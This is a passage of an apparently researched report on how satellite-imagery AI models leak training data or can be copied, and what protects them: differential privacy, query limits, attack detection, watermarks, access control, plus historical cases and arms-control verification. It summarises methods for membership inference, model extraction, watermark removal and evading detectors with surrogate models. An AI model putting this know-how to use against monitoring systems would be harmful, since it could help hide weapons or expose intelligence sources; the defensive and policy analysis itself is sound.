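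Accuracy probably falls most on unusual tiles. The model tends to get them wrong at first, which produces large gradients, and the algorithm then shrinks those gradients. Feldman's result on rare cases supports this, since a model that cannot memorise them must lose some accuracy. These rare cases may be the objects a monitoring agency most wants to find.

### Accuracy on satellite images

Tobaben and colleagues included two collections of overhead imagery in their tests. EuroSAT has Sentinel-2 images of ten types of land cover, and RESISC45 has images of 45 types of scene. The team started with a ResNet-50 already trained on public photographs, and adapted its final layer and a small number of other parameters using 1,000 images from each collection. They set δ at 0.001, which raises the limit on membership inference slightly.

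| ε | Most members any test can find at 0.1% false positives | EuroSAT: accuracy | RESISC45: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37% | 79.2% | 21.1% |
| 2 | 0.84% | 85.1% | 35.2% |
| 4 | 5.6% | 88.8% | 49.5% |
| 8 | Almost 100% | 92.1% | 61.3% |
| No privacy | 100% | 95.0% | 81.9% |

With ε = 1, accuracy falls by 16 percentage points on EuroSAT and by 61 points on RESISC45. Much of the difference probably comes from the number of images per category, which is about 100 for EuroSAT and 22 for RESISC45. The noise is the same size regardless of how many images a category has, so it affects small categories more.

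More data reduces the loss. On everyday photographs and pictures of house numbers, Tobaben and colleagues estimated that private training needs 4 to 8 times as many images to match ordinary training when ε is 8, and 20 to 35 times as many when ε is 1. They based these figures on ordinary models trained on 5 or 10 images per category. By that estimate, an agency with ten pictures of a missile launcher would need 200 to 350 when ε is 1, and may have no way to get them.

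Starting from a model already trained on similar images also helps. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) compares starting points for private training on chest X-rays, with ε no higher than 1. On one collection, a model pretrained on everyday photographs scored 59.4, and one pretrained on other chest X-rays scored 90.5. Satellite developers may gain a similar advantage by starting from public satellite models such as Prithvi-EO-2.0.

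Training from scratch with differential privacy sacrifices much more accuracy. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) cites an accuracy of 56.4 per cent for DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 with ε = 1, while the same kind of network reaches over 95 per cent without privacy. The paper's own method reaches 82.96 per cent, but it protects only the training images, not their labels. That would be the wrong choice for an agency that trains on commercial images with labels from a classified sensor, because the agency needs to keep those labels secret.

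An owner could also publish artificial images from a privately trained generator and let others train on those. *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (2026) tests this on EuroSAT. With ε between 3 and 10, classifiers trained only on the artificial images correctly classified 33 to 40 per cent of real ones, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The artificial images therefore contain some useful information, but far less than the real ones. Generators trained with DP-SGD gave worse results at every privacy budget (ε).

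### How real attacks compare with the limit

Tobaben and colleagues also ran LiRA against models adapted to CIFAR-100 with only ten photographs per category. When they trained only the final layer, without privacy protection, the attack identified 82.2 per cent of the training images at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Adapting a public model to a handful of secret images could therefore reveal which images were used. Jebreel and Sánchez found that starting from a pretrained model reduced leakage, but they had thousands of training images per category. Leakage in Tobaben and colleagues' experiments also fell as they added images.

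With ε = 2 and a few more trainable parameters, the attack found 0.3 per cent of members, below the theoretical worst-case limit of 0.84 per cent for that setting. An owner might therefore accept a larger ε than the formula alone would justify, but would then be relying on the weakness of known attacks, and differential privacy is meant to avoid that reliance.

The experiments also show why the noise works. The ordinary models classified nearly all their training images correctly but did much worse on new ones. With strong privacy, accuracy was about the same on both, so LiRA had little difference to detect.

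### Protecting a tile does not protect a place

The guarantee covers one record, and in most satellite training sets a record is a tile. Suppose a naval base appears in 50 tiles. Removing the base means removing 50 records, and each removal can multiply the probabilities by another e^ε. The guarantee for the base is therefore only

ε for the site = 50 × ε for a tile

If ε is 1 for each tile, it is 50 for the base's 50 tiles together, and e^50 is about 5 × 10²¹. A bound that large puts no practical limit on inferring place membership. This is a worst case, and pictures of the same quay may reveal much less than 50 independent records would, but the proof does not guarantee that.

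To guarantee ε = 1 for the base, the owner would have to train with ε = 0.02 for each tile. δ for the base would also be about 85 times its value for a single tile, so a per-tile δ of 0.001 would allow failures of up to 8.5 per cent. Judging by the RESISC45 results, a detector trained with that much noise on a small archive would be close to useless.

Alternatively, the algorithm can treat all the tiles of a site as one record and shorten their combined gradient to the length it would allow a single tile. Tobaben and colleagues did the equivalent for people, using about 400,000 everyday photographs from some 50,000 users. With ε = 2, the average precision of their best model fell from 74.7 to 59 per cent. They had over 41,000 users in training. An archive of 500 sites has about 80 times fewer units among which to hide one, so the drop would probably be larger.

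The owner must also know which tiles belong together. Coordinates are enough to group the tiles of an airfield or a port, but a particular ship or missile launcher can appear at many sites, so protecting it would require grouping tiles by object. Neither approach can hide a whole region, which requires other methods, such as Lanier and colleagues' training on edge maps.

In federated learning, partners can add noise to their updates, which limits what the server can reconstruct from them. They can also use cryptography that lets the server see only the sum of all updates. Tobaben and colleagues describe this as a partial defence against an untrustworthy server. It does not protect the finished model, and it fails with only two partners, because either one can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's.

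### Labels, rounding and limits on queries

Differential privacy doesn't protect the model against copying. To slow copying, an owner can give less information in each answer or give fewer answers.

Returning only labels makes copying harder, especially when the adversary's images differ from the owner's and there are many categories. Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022), in *HODA*, copied two photograph classifiers with 50,000 images from an unrelated collection. The copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier had a fidelity of 80 per cent when trained on full scores and 72 per cent when trained on labels. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, with ten times as many categories, fidelity fell from 65 to 35 per cent. This defence is much weaker against an adversary with suitable images. Oliynyk and colleagues reached a fidelity of 96.8 per cent from labels alone, using images from the target's own collection.

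Hiding the scores also prevents an adversary from running LiRA in its usual form. They can still use a correct label as weak evidence of membership. They could also replace the missing score by submitting slightly altered versions of the image and counting how many changes it takes to flip the label. Suri and colleagues' attack on the training distribution lost less than eight percentage points of accuracy when the target returned only labels.

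Withholding confidence scores also makes the system less useful to customers. A rescue team may want to see every possible building, including doubtful ones, while a mapping agency may prefer fewer false alarms. Without scores, neither can set its own threshold, so the owner has to choose one for everybody.

Rounding is a milder measure, and its effect depends on how coarse it is. In the earlier LiRA example, the target returned a confidence of 0.989 for a picture of an airfield, a score about 20 times as likely from a model that had trained on the picture as from one that had not. Rounding to two decimal places gives 0.99, which covers scores from 0.985 to 0.995. A score in that range is about 24 times as likely from a model that trained on the picture, so this rounding does not weaken the evidence. Rounding to one decimal place gives 1.0, which covers everything from 0.95 upwards, and the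 ratio falls to about 5.

Rounding protects a simple final layer less well. An adversary who solves equations for its weights needs accurate values of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's confidence. Rounding p to two decimal places can shift that value by as much as 0.7 when p is near 0.99, but by only 0.02 when p is near 0.50. The adversary would therefore choose places the model is unsure about and collect extra scores to average out the remaining error.

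Query limits are most effective against attacks that use only synthetic images, because these usually take millions of queries. At 1,000 tiles a day, a million queries would take almost three years, but 10,000 would take ten days. The limit could not be much lower without obstructing ordinary work, such as mapping the buildings of a large city. Query limits hardly affect membership inference, because the adversary trains the shadow models privately and needs only one or a few queries for each candidate image.

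An adversary can get around a limit by opening several accounts, so the owner also has to check who the customers are. Vetting makes false accounts more expensive and gives the owner someone to hold responsible. However, approved customers can still pass answers to somebody else, and an adversary may recruit or hack them. Strict vetting also excludes small aid groups and researchers, who may have the least money and time for paperwork.

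### Spotting an attack in the query log

An owner can also look for customers whose queries are unusual. *HODA* does this by measuring how hard each submitted image is for the model. The owner saves copies of the model at intervals during training. Each copy then classifies the submitted image, and the image's hardness is the point in training after which the answer stops changing.

Suppose the owner has five saved copies of the model, numbered 0 to 4. If all five label a tile "forest", its hardness is 0. If they label it port, airport, port, airport and airport, in that order, its hardness is 3, because the label is stable only from copy 3 onwards. The owner compares the spread of hardness in a customer's queries with the spread in ordinary images, and treats the customer as an attacker if the two differ by more than a set amount. The method doesn't need the correct labels.

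Sadeghzadeh and colleagues tested attacks that used either altered images or photographs from other collections. Both kinds of attack used very few easy images, and the method could usually recognise an attack after 100 queries. This is early enough to stop the adversary long before they have a good copy of the model. The owner needs more computing power, because several saved copies of the model have to process every image.

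The method assumes that the adversary has few or no images like those in the training set. That assumption is weak for a model that detects ordinary aircraft, since anyone can buy pictures of airports. The method may also flag honest customers. For example, a shipping company might submit hundreds of images of Arctic ports, which would probably be hard for a model trained mostly on temperate regions. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues describe another detector, SEAT, that looks for many similar images from one customer. Satellite customers often monitor the same runway for months, so SEAT could raise false alarms too.

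Neither method would detect a single membership query. Both methods also have little to examine in a service like Planet's aircraft feed, which takes no images from customers.

Some defences instead alter the answers, adding small errors to the scores so that a surrogate trained on them copies the original model less accurately. This makes the product worse for every customer unless the owner alters only the scores sent to suspected attackers, which depends on identifying them correctly.

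### Watermarks in satellite models

A watermark is a hidden mark that lets an owner prove that someone has copied a model. It does not prevent copying, and it is useful only if the owner finds the copy and can enforce its claim through a court or contract. A company may be able to sue a competitor that sells a copy of its detector, but an intelligence agency has little use for proof that a foreign military is secretly running one.

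Watermarks come in two forms. With a black-box watermark, the owner trains the model to give odd answers to certain secret images, called triggers, and later submits those images to the suspected copy to see whether it gives the same answers. A white-box watermark is a code embedded in the model's parameters, so the owner has to obtain the suspected copy's parameters to check for it.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Verification and Traceability for Remote Sensing Object Detection Models*, combined both forms in aircraft and object detectors. They placed a small black-and-white grid, 25 pixels wide, in 4 per cent of the training images and labelled each grid as an aeroplane. The trained detector then detected an aeroplane wherever the grid appeared, which an independently trained detector would not do. They counted a model as copied if it recognised more than 70 per cent of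 the grids. They also gave each buyer's copy its own code, stored in the signs (positive or negative) of certain groups of parameters, so that the owner could trace a leaked copy to its buyer.

The grid carries a risk that the team did not measure. Anyone who learned the pattern could make the detector report aircraft that do not exist, at least by editing the pattern into images. It is unknown whether a pattern painted on the ground would have the same effect.

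Zou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Stealthy White-Box Watermarking for Intellectual Property Protection*, stored a 128-bit code in pairs of parameters. Training pushed the first parameter of a pair above the second to encode a 1, and below it to encode a 0. Each bit was stored in several pairs and read by voting across them. The team chose parameters that had little effect on detection, and simulated removal attempts during training so that the code would survive them.

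A model without the watermark matches about half of the bits by chance, so Zou and colleagues required a match of 75 per cent, or 96 bits. If the bits matched independently, fewer than one in ten million models without the watermark would reach that threshold.

Hyperspectral models need less obvious triggers, because a visible pattern would distort the light spectrum of every pixel it touched. In *Do You Steal My Model?*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of each material, such as soil or grass, was in every pixel, and hid the owner's signature in small changes to those amounts. If a thief invents different triggers and claims to own the model, the real owner can help settle the dispute by extracting the signature from the genuine triggers.

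| Watermark | Change in accuracy | Share of triggers or code recognised | Removal methods tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid and buyer's code, detectors (2025) | −0.37 to +0.70 points | At least 88% of grids, 100% of the code | Further training, pruning |
| Pairs of parameters, detectors (2026) | −0.11 to +0.08 points | 100% of the code | Further training, quantisation |
| Hidden signature, hyperspectral classifiers (2025) | −0.31 to +0.44 points | 96–100% of triggers | Further training, pruning, quantisation |

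Pruning deletes parameters, and quantisation stores them less precisely. A thief might do either to shrink a stolen model or damage its watermark.

All three watermarks held up well. After further training, Chen and colleagues' detectors still recognised more than 91 per cent of the grids. In one of their pruning tests, detection quality fell below 50 per cent once they had deleted 20 per cent of the parameters in the pruned layers, but the watermark stayed above 50 per cent until they had deleted 60 per cent, so a thief who pruned the model this way would ruin it before removing the watermark. When Zou and colleagues reduced the precision of the parameters, they recovered their own code in full, but only 87 to 90 per cent of the code from Chen and colleagues' method.

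The hyperspectral watermark's one weakness appeared when Yang and colleagues pruned one of their three models by 30 per cent. That model then recognised only 68 per cent of the triggers, although its accuracy was still about 97 per cent. Models without the watermark never recognised more than 8 per cent, so even the weakened watermark would be strong evidence.

### Resold files and copies made from answers

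The removal tests in all three studies started from a copied parameter file. This matches cases where a buyer resells a detector or a thief takes it from a server. None of the studies tested its watermark on a surrogate trained on the model's outputs.

A surrogate has its own parameters, so a code embedded in the original's parameters does not carry over, and the black-box triggers may not either. An adversary who copies the grid-marked detector by querying it with ordinary pictures of airfields never shows it the grid, so the surrogate's training data does not link a grid to an aeroplane. A watermark in the answers, such as Koda's method of marking the returned boxes, is better suited to countering this attack.

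Protection against extraction can also reduce accuracy. For comparison, Yang and colleagues applied a watermark that other researchers had designed to survive extraction. It lowered a hyperspectral classifier's accuracy from 98.07 to 93.16 per cent on one dataset, and by less than one percentage point on the other two. They tested the watermark's resistance to pruning, but not to extraction.

Recent attacks on ordinary photograph classifiers suggest that such watermarks are easier to remove than their designers thought. In *Dataset Reduction and Watermark Removal via Self-supervised Learning for Model Extraction Attack*, Luan, Tan and colleagues (2026) first trained an encoder on unlabelled images, without using the target. They then submitted a varied selection of images to the target, received only labels, and used these to train a single new layer on top of the encoder. The copy therefore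 learned most of what it knew about images without the target, which left little opportunity for the watermark to transfer.

Luan and colleagues used 10,000 queries to copy a watermarked CIFAR-10 classifier. Their copy was 85 per cent accurate, compared with 87 per cent for the original. It responded to fewer than 10 per cent of the watermark triggers, while copies made with earlier attacks responded to about 30 per cent. An adversary targeting a satellite imagery model could try the same approach with a public encoder, without having to train one, although Luan and colleagues did not test overhead images.

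Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Class-feature Watermark*, developed an attack that removes watermarks from extracted copies of a model. It cut the success rates of existing watermarks by at least 88.79 per cent. They then designed a watermark to resist the attack by adding a whole extra category of unrelated images rather than altering individual images, which leaves fewer small irregularities to erase. Copies still recognised at least 70.15 per cent of the added images after extraction and attempted removal. The watermark is designed for classifiers, and nobody appears to have tested it on a satellite detector.

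### Access control, separate models and stolen parameters

The 2025 NIST taxonomy warns that determined attackers with enough resources can get around query limits and detection of suspicious queries. It also notes that differential privacy protects the training data but not the model. Owners still depend, then, on ordinary security, starting with control over who can use the model and what each person can see.

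Few users need every kind of access. An analyst who reads finished maps does not need to submit images, and a customer who submits images may not need scores. The owner can give each group only the access its work requires and keep the training tiles and labels on a separate system. An intruder who broke into the prediction service would then still have to infer the training data from the model. The separation inconveniences developers, who have to move between systems to find out why a detector made a mistake.

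Separate models offer stronger protection. An agency could give its partners a detector trained only on commercial images and keep another, trained on classified images, for its own analysts. The partners' detector cannot reveal the classified tiles, provided the agency also keeps classified labels out of its training data and does not use the analysts' detector to label that data. The partners get a less accurate detector, and the agency has to maintain two.

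Small differences between versions can create a new leak. Suppose two customers receive detectors that are identical except that one was trained with pictures of a particular shipyard. If the customers compare answers, they may notice that the detectors disagree mainly about that shipyard. Each additional version also weakens the differential privacy guarantee. An owner who trains three models on the same tiles, each with ε = 1, can promise only ε = 3 against someone who obtains all three.

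The parameter file needs the most protection, because anyone who steals it can run the model without the owner's restrictions on outputs. Encryption protects the file in storage, but the computer has to decrypt the parameters to use them. An owner who runs the model only on its own servers has fewer copies to guard than one who installs it on drones and field terminals, but a field terminal then can't use the model when it has no connection.

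One type of watermark makes a stolen file less useful. Yang and colleagues describe a method that adds a "passport" layer to a network, which performs poorly without the correct passport values. This helps if the thief gets the parameters but not the passport. An offline field terminal needs both, so someone who captures it while it is running may get both.

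## What the leaks mean for the secrecy of monitoring

Defences that reduce accuracy or cost money are worth having only if the leaks they prevent would do real harm. Learning that one tile was in a training set harms nobody by itself, but it can lead to harm if an adversary uses that knowledge, for instance to hide an object or track down an informant, and the owner fails to notice in time.

Jingjie He (2025), in *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix*, considers these threats to satellite monitoring for arms control. She works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and prepared the analysis for a conference of the CTBTO, the organisation that runs the monitoring network for the treaty banning nuclear tests. It covers four threats: data poisoning, evasion, data inference and model extraction. She proposes a defence with six parts:

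- control over access to data and models, and over their quality
- more robust AI frameworks
- better monitoring by the satellite systems
- more knowledge and awareness among the people involved
- risk management that adapts more easily
- plans for contingencies

Customer vetting, separate models and encrypted parameter files would fit under the first part. The last two parts matter because the first can fail. An owner who expects a model to leak can decide in advance which other sensor or team of analysts will take over.

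She returned to the subject in May 2026 with *The emerging AI battlespace*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The works it cites on attacks against satellite and aerial imagery all appear from their titles to deal with evasion or poisoning. It also cites research on data inference and extraction, but none of those titles mentions satellite or aerial imagery.

### From leak to harm

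A state that learns which of its sites an agency used to train a model may tighten security there. It may also ask how the agency knew about them. If only a few officials knew what a certain building was for, a correct label in the training set could point to an informant among them.

However, the sites in a training set are not necessarily the sites the owner watches. Developers need reliable labels, and an agency's most reliable labels may be for its own airfields and those of its allies. The agency could train an aircraft detector mostly on friendly bases and then use it to watch hostile ones. A site's absence from the training set also doesn't show that it is unwatched, because a detector can monitor thousands of places it was never trained on.

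If a leaked image shows how much detail a satellite's sensor can resolve, the adversary learns something about the monitoring of every site the satellite passes over. Such a leak is also harder to remedy, because the owner can retrain a model in days or weeks but may need years to replace a satellite.

A surrogate also lets the adversary test in private, as often as they like, whether they have hidden an object. Without one, they can test only by placing the object under the real satellite, and a failed attempt may alert the owner. But results on the surrogate may not carry over to the target model. In the earlier example of two building classifiers, the target shared only half of the surrogate's mistakes. An adversary who relied on that surrogate would have roughly even odds of escaping detection and could not tell in advance whether they would.

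Repeated monitoring also limits the harm, as long as the detector's misses are random. If each pass of the satellite gives an independent chance of detection,

probability of missing an object on every pass = (1 − recall)ⁿ

where n is the number of passes. With its recall of 0.78, Planet's aircraft detector would miss the same aircraft on four independent passes only 0.2 per cent of the time. The formula fails if the detector has a consistent weakness, such as one kind of object that it never recognises. More passes then make no difference.

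### The spy-satellite photograph of 2019

In August 2019, US President Donald Trump posted a photograph on Twitter of an Iranian launch pad where a rocket had exploded. Spaceflight Now's *Surveillance photos reveal apparent explosion on Iranian launch pad* describes how analysts and amateur satellite trackers found the photograph's likely source within hours. A journalist worked out from the shadows that the picture was taken between 1.30 and 2.30 in the afternoon. A graduate student calculated from public orbital data that USA-224, a classified American satellite, had passed over the site shortly after 2.10. An experienced satellite tracker in the Netherlands then found that the picture's viewing angle matched the satellite's.

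The photograph also revealed the resolution of the satellite's images, which *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) puts at 10 centimetres or better, about three times as sharp as most high-resolution commercial imagery. Morić and Korda write that until then, nobody outside government knew what these satellites could do.

Outsiders could have made a good estimate, however. Satellite trackers believed that USA-224 carried a mirror 2.4 metres wide, the same size as the Hubble Space Telescope's. The smallest detail that a telescope can resolve is roughly

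detail = 1.22 × wavelength × distance / mirror width

For green light with a wavelength of 500 nanometres and a distance of 400 kilometres, this gives about 10 centimetres. The photograph was evidence that the satellite really performed this well.

Brumfiel (2022), in *Trump tweeted an image from a spy satellite, declassified document shows*, interviewed Robert Cardillo, who until 2019 directed the US agency that produced the image. Cardillo was certain other countries had used it to learn about American satellites. He assumed Russia and Iran had studied it closely, because the United States would have done the same with a Russian image. But the article gives no example of a country that changed its behaviour as a result, so the damage is unknown.

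The secret has also lost some of its value. According to Morić and Korda, the satellite companies Maxar and Airbus now offer software-enhanced images that they describe as equivalent to 15-centimetre resolution. In 2021 another company, Albedo, received a US licence to sell images at around 10 centimetres.

This leak came from a photograph of a printed briefing page and involved no AI. It most resembles the theft of a training image. Outsiders saw the picture in nearly its original quality, which the reconstruction attacks in earlier sections rarely achieve with large images. The case shows how much people can learn from one good image by combining it with public information.

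### India's hidden test preparations

In late 1995 American satellites detected signs that India was preparing a nuclear test at Pokhran. Burr (2013), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the episode, writes that the US ambassador showed a senior Indian official a satellite photograph of the site and warned against a test. India did not go ahead. Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for the US Congress, notes that many observers credited the American protest. Burr writes that the prime minister, Narasimha Rao, had authorised preparations but was not going to carry out the test, partly because of his own doubts about nuclear weapons.

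On 11 and 13 May 1998, India's new government carried out several nuclear tests that surprised US intelligence. Burr writes that India had learned from 1995 and earlier episodes and concealed its preparations far better. Best says only that the 1995 protest may have given India insight into what American intelligence could detect.

Concealment was only one reason for the surprise. Best reports that the agencies monitored Pokhran regularly but not constantly. A review led by retired admiral David Jeremiah found that they collected many more images than their analysts could examine. According to Burr, satellite imagery could have given early warning, but nobody analysed it in time. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, adds that India had come close to testing before and pulled back, which may have helped convince analysts that it would do so again. Nobody can say how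 much difference the 1995 photograph made.

This case did not involve AI either, but it shows how outsiders can learn what a closed system has found. India could not query American intelligence, but it learned from the protest that the satellites had detected its preparations, and from the photograph what those preparations looked like from above. A government that protests or imposes sanctions because of something its monitoring found reveals a little about that monitoring. If the United States had kept quiet in 1995, it would have protected the method but could not have used what it had found.

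AI could help with the backlog that Jeremiah described by choosing which images analysts should look at first. That would also make the model's mistakes more important, because if analysts looked only at the images it selected, they would never see the evidence it missed.

### What access adversaries really have

Customers of commercial services have the easiest access, though not always to a single model. *How artificial intelligence can help countries cut through the fog of war* (Nasir, 2025) describes a platform from the US company Vantor that combines data from satellites, drones and ground systems into a live 3D picture. If customers see only the combined result, they may not know which sensor or model produced a given detail, which would make any one model harder to copy.

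Classified systems normally offer outsiders no access. The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (2026) reports on a system from a Chinese military university that analyses satellite images of ports. When a user asks for an analysis of port operations, the system divides the request into tasks such as ship detection, vessel classification and traffic prediction. An intruder who obtained a record of these requests could see which ports interested the users without using membership inference.

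The table compares the access that an adversary might have to different systems. The evidence comes from the experiments in earlier sections.

| System | Secret at risk | Attack | Access needed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial service that accepts images | What the model detects and misses | Model extraction | Thousands of queries with suitable images | Strong for accuracy on everyday photographs, weaker for shared mistakes, none published on overhead imagery |
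| Commercial service that accepts images | Whether an image was in the training set | Membership inference | Scores for the candidate images, and similar images for shadow models | Moderate, from classifiers trained on two public collections of overhead imagery |
| Commercial feed that chooses its own images | What the model detects and misses | Model extraction | A subscription with both images and detections | None published |
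| Public embedding product | How the model turns images into embeddings | Training a copy on the published embeddings | Free downloads and matching images | Strong for ordinary land cover, because of BetaEarth, but none for rare objects |
| Public embedding product | Which place a leaked embedding describes | Predicting coordinates, or searching for an exact match | The embedding, and embeddings of known places | Direct but limited for prediction, from 284 solar farms |
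| Joint training scheme | A partner's images | Reconstruction from updates | Each partner's separate updates, and sometimes control of the model's design | Strong for small everyday photographs, none published on satellite imagery |
| Joint training scheme | The region a partner's images came from | Distribution inference | The partner's model or updates | Weak, from three satellite classifiers trained separately |
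| Classified system | Watched sites, sensor and blind spots | Any of the above | Stolen parameters, an insider or leaked outputs | None published |
| Model on a satellite or drone | The parameters, and through them the blind spots | Theft from a ground system, or measurements of captured hardware | A copy of the file, or the device itself | Laboratory results on simple networks, none published on satellite hardware |

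The best evidence comes from systems whose owners publish a great deal and have few secrets. The lack of published evidence for classified systems does not show that they are safe, because neither a successful attacker nor an agency that discovered the attack would have much reason to announce it.

Partners in a joint training scheme have legitimate access, so the owner protects itself mainly by choosing them carefully and limiting what they receive. When a model runs on board a satellite, the copies the operator keeps on the ground need the most protection.

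### The case for scepticism

Even if all these attacks work, states may have easier ways to defeat a monitoring system. The research organisation RAND examined this question for the US Department of Defense in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable object from a system that combined optical images, radar images and intercepted signals. They concluded that such attacks posed less risk to the department than academic research implied.

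Part of the study measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the target model. The team trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs, and it classified 73 per cent of unaltered images correctly. They then altered the images to fool it, using different amounts of information about the classifier. Except in the white-box case, the attacker prepared the altered images on their own model.

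| What the attacker knew | Fall in accuracy | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The parameters | 65 points | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 points | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 points | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 points | 16% |
| Neither | 55 points | 18% |

The attacker in the last row had less than black-box access, because they never saw the target's outputs. They gathered their own training images and guessed the architecture wrongly, but still did most of the damage. In this test, using a perfect copy of the target would have made the attack only 10 points more effective. Blurring the attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor made it only 2 points less effective.

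This suggests that attackers may not need to extract the model, but it does not show that evasion is easy in practice. The attacker altered image files directly, whereas someone under satellite surveillance can change only what is on the ground. The RAND team expected that an intruder who could alter the files inside the owner's network could also do more destructive things. It found that attacks on AI from outside the network are difficult to design and deploy, and that other methods are often cheaper and more effective.

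The results also show that an owner can gain only a limited amount by replacing a stolen model. The RAND team considered keeping several independent models in reserve and switching to another after a theft. In their experiment, this would at best move the attacker from the first row of the table to one of the lower ones. The owner would also have to divide the training images among the models. The team found that dividing them generally did more harm than good, because each model was weaker and easier to attack.

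More recent work on overhead images also suggests that an attacker can fool a model without extracting it. In *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered images from public collections of ships and aircraft so that the images fooled models they had not been designed for. Their method outperformed 12 earlier ones across six stand-in models. With one of the stand-in models, it raised the success rate by an average of 17.28 per cent. These experiments also changed digital images, so they provide little evidence about physical objects, but they do show that the effect extends to overhead images.

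Defense One (2025) describes Chinese military writing that recommends attacking the data, algorithms and computing power behind AI-assisted reconnaissance at the same time. This is evidence that governments are interested in such attacks, but it doesn't prove that anyone can carry them out. None of these attacks requires a copy of the model, although a copy could help an attacker find weaknesses in the algorithm.

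Ordinary spying may also be a more direct way for an adversary to learn which sites the agency watches. Membership inference may produce a list full of false alarms, but an insider could name the sites and explain why the agency watches them, and someone who stole the training files could read them without having to infer what they contain.

Spying through human sources may become harder, though. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, says AI is already changing how intelligence officers work with these sources, and notes that some people think emerging technology threatens this kind of spying altogether. If recruiting insiders became harder or more dangerous, states would have more reason to attack models from outside.

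An attacker who prepares an attack on an unrelated public model may expect it to work most of the time, but someone with one important object to hide needs to know whether it will work on that object. Extracting a faithful copy of the target model could help them predict this. The copies in earlier experiments were not that faithful, since they gave the target's answer on only 21 to 51 per cent of the images the target got wrong.

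Using several sensors makes the adversary's task even harder. Suppose an adversary can fool an optical detector 60 per cent of the time, but a radar detector still has an 80 per cent chance of finding the object. If their errors are independent, both detectors miss the object only 12 per cent of the time.

For a classified system with several sensors and no outside users, the sceptics have the better argument at present. Their case is weaker for commercial services, because an adversary can lawfully subscribe to one and collect its answers. Governments buy from the same companies. Planet, for example, sells images to the US government, which uses them to detect changes that government satellites can then photograph in more detail.

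### Secrecy and trust in arms control

Arms control adds a reason for openness. A state under inspection may want to examine the model whose output could be used to accuse it of cheating, while the inspecting state may fear that this would reveal what the model fails to detect.

The issue has become more pressing since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for on-site inspections. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that Trump declined a Russian proposal to respect the treaty's main limits for another year, and that his administration wanted talks that included China.

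In November 2025, Morić and Korda suggested a replacement that would rely on satellites instead of inspectors. The parties would exchange data about their weapons and make some of the weapons visible from above, for example by opening the door of a missile silo when a satellite passed. An AI system would detect, classify and count bombers in radar images. It would then direct higher-resolution optical satellites to read the identification codes painted on the aircraft.

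Much of this monitoring would not require secret sensors. According to official guidelines that Morić and Korda cite, images with a resolution of 1.2 to 2.5 metres can show an open silo door. A resolution of 2.5 to 4.5 metres is enough to see the vehicles and equipment needed to load a missile. Commercial satellites provide much sharper images. A state could therefore publish evidence of a violation without exposing its own satellites, and a model trained only on commercial images would have no classified images to leak.

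Some tasks may still need secret sensors. Morić and Korda are unsure whether commercial images can reliably show that an open silo contains a missile, though they think satellites with a resolution of about 10 centimetres could do so in good conditions. If a state used classified images to train a model for this task, sharing the model would again put the images at risk.

The UN's disarmament research institute has proposed "demonstrative verification", which requires even less agreement (UNIDIR, 2025). A state chooses to prove its compliance without a treaty, using open data and widely available monitoring tools. If those tools included a public AI model, everyone could check its results, but everyone, including a state that wanted to cheat, would also have white-box access to it.

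Arms control scholars knew of this problem long before such models existed. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) calls it the transparency-security trade-off and considers how AI and advanced satellites might change it. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use the trade-off to explain why arms control is so rare. States need enough access to judge whether a rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses they could exploit in a war.

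The article concerns agreements about AI itself, but the argument also applies to a shared monitoring model. To check the model for errors, the inspected state would run it on many images and compare the results with what the state knows is there. A state looking for blind spots would do the same, so the owner could not easily allow error checks while preventing searches for blind spots.

Limiting the number of tests may not protect the model, since 65 precise scores can be enough to copy a detector that is a single layer on top of public embeddings. The owner could also return only labels and let both sides choose the test images together. A neutral body could run the tests and publish only the overall error rates. These measures would show how well the model works on average, but the inspected state would have to trust that the images were a fair sample.

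The parties may not need to share the model to settle a particular accusation. If one state says that a commercial image shows an undeclared bomber, the other can examine the same image and dispute the finding. This protects the accused state from false alarms without revealing much about what the detector misses. But it does not help a state judge whether the system would catch a rival's violations. A state could judge that better with its own model, and states without the money or expertise to build one would have to rely on somebody else's.

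A public failure can damage trust in monitoring even when the system's details remain secret. After India's 1998 nuclear tests, *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* (1998) quoted a Senate aide who asked what the failure meant for satellites' ability to verify a nuclear test ban treaty, which the Senate was then considering. The owner of an AI system could face a similar question after a well-publicised miss, and might have to reveal more about the system to restore confidence.

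Cooperation can reduce the damage from a leaked model. If a state has agreed to display a missile or an aircraft, it gains little by making the object hard to recognise, because the object's absence from the count would raise questions. Undeclared weapons are a greater problem, but Morić and Korda argue that a militarily significant violation would involve many weapons and continuing activity, so inspectors could look for inconsistencies over a long period. A blind spot that hides one aircraft in one image therefore matters less for a treaty on large arsenals than for an agency searching for a single missile launcher.

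Treaty rules offer only partial protection. Under the SALT II agreement of 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to use concealment that would impede verification. Morić and Korda want any new agreement to keep the principle of non-interference. It is unclear whether such a rule would forbid a state from testing evasion on a private copy of a model. Satellites could not detect the test, and the other side might learn of it only if the state later used the results.

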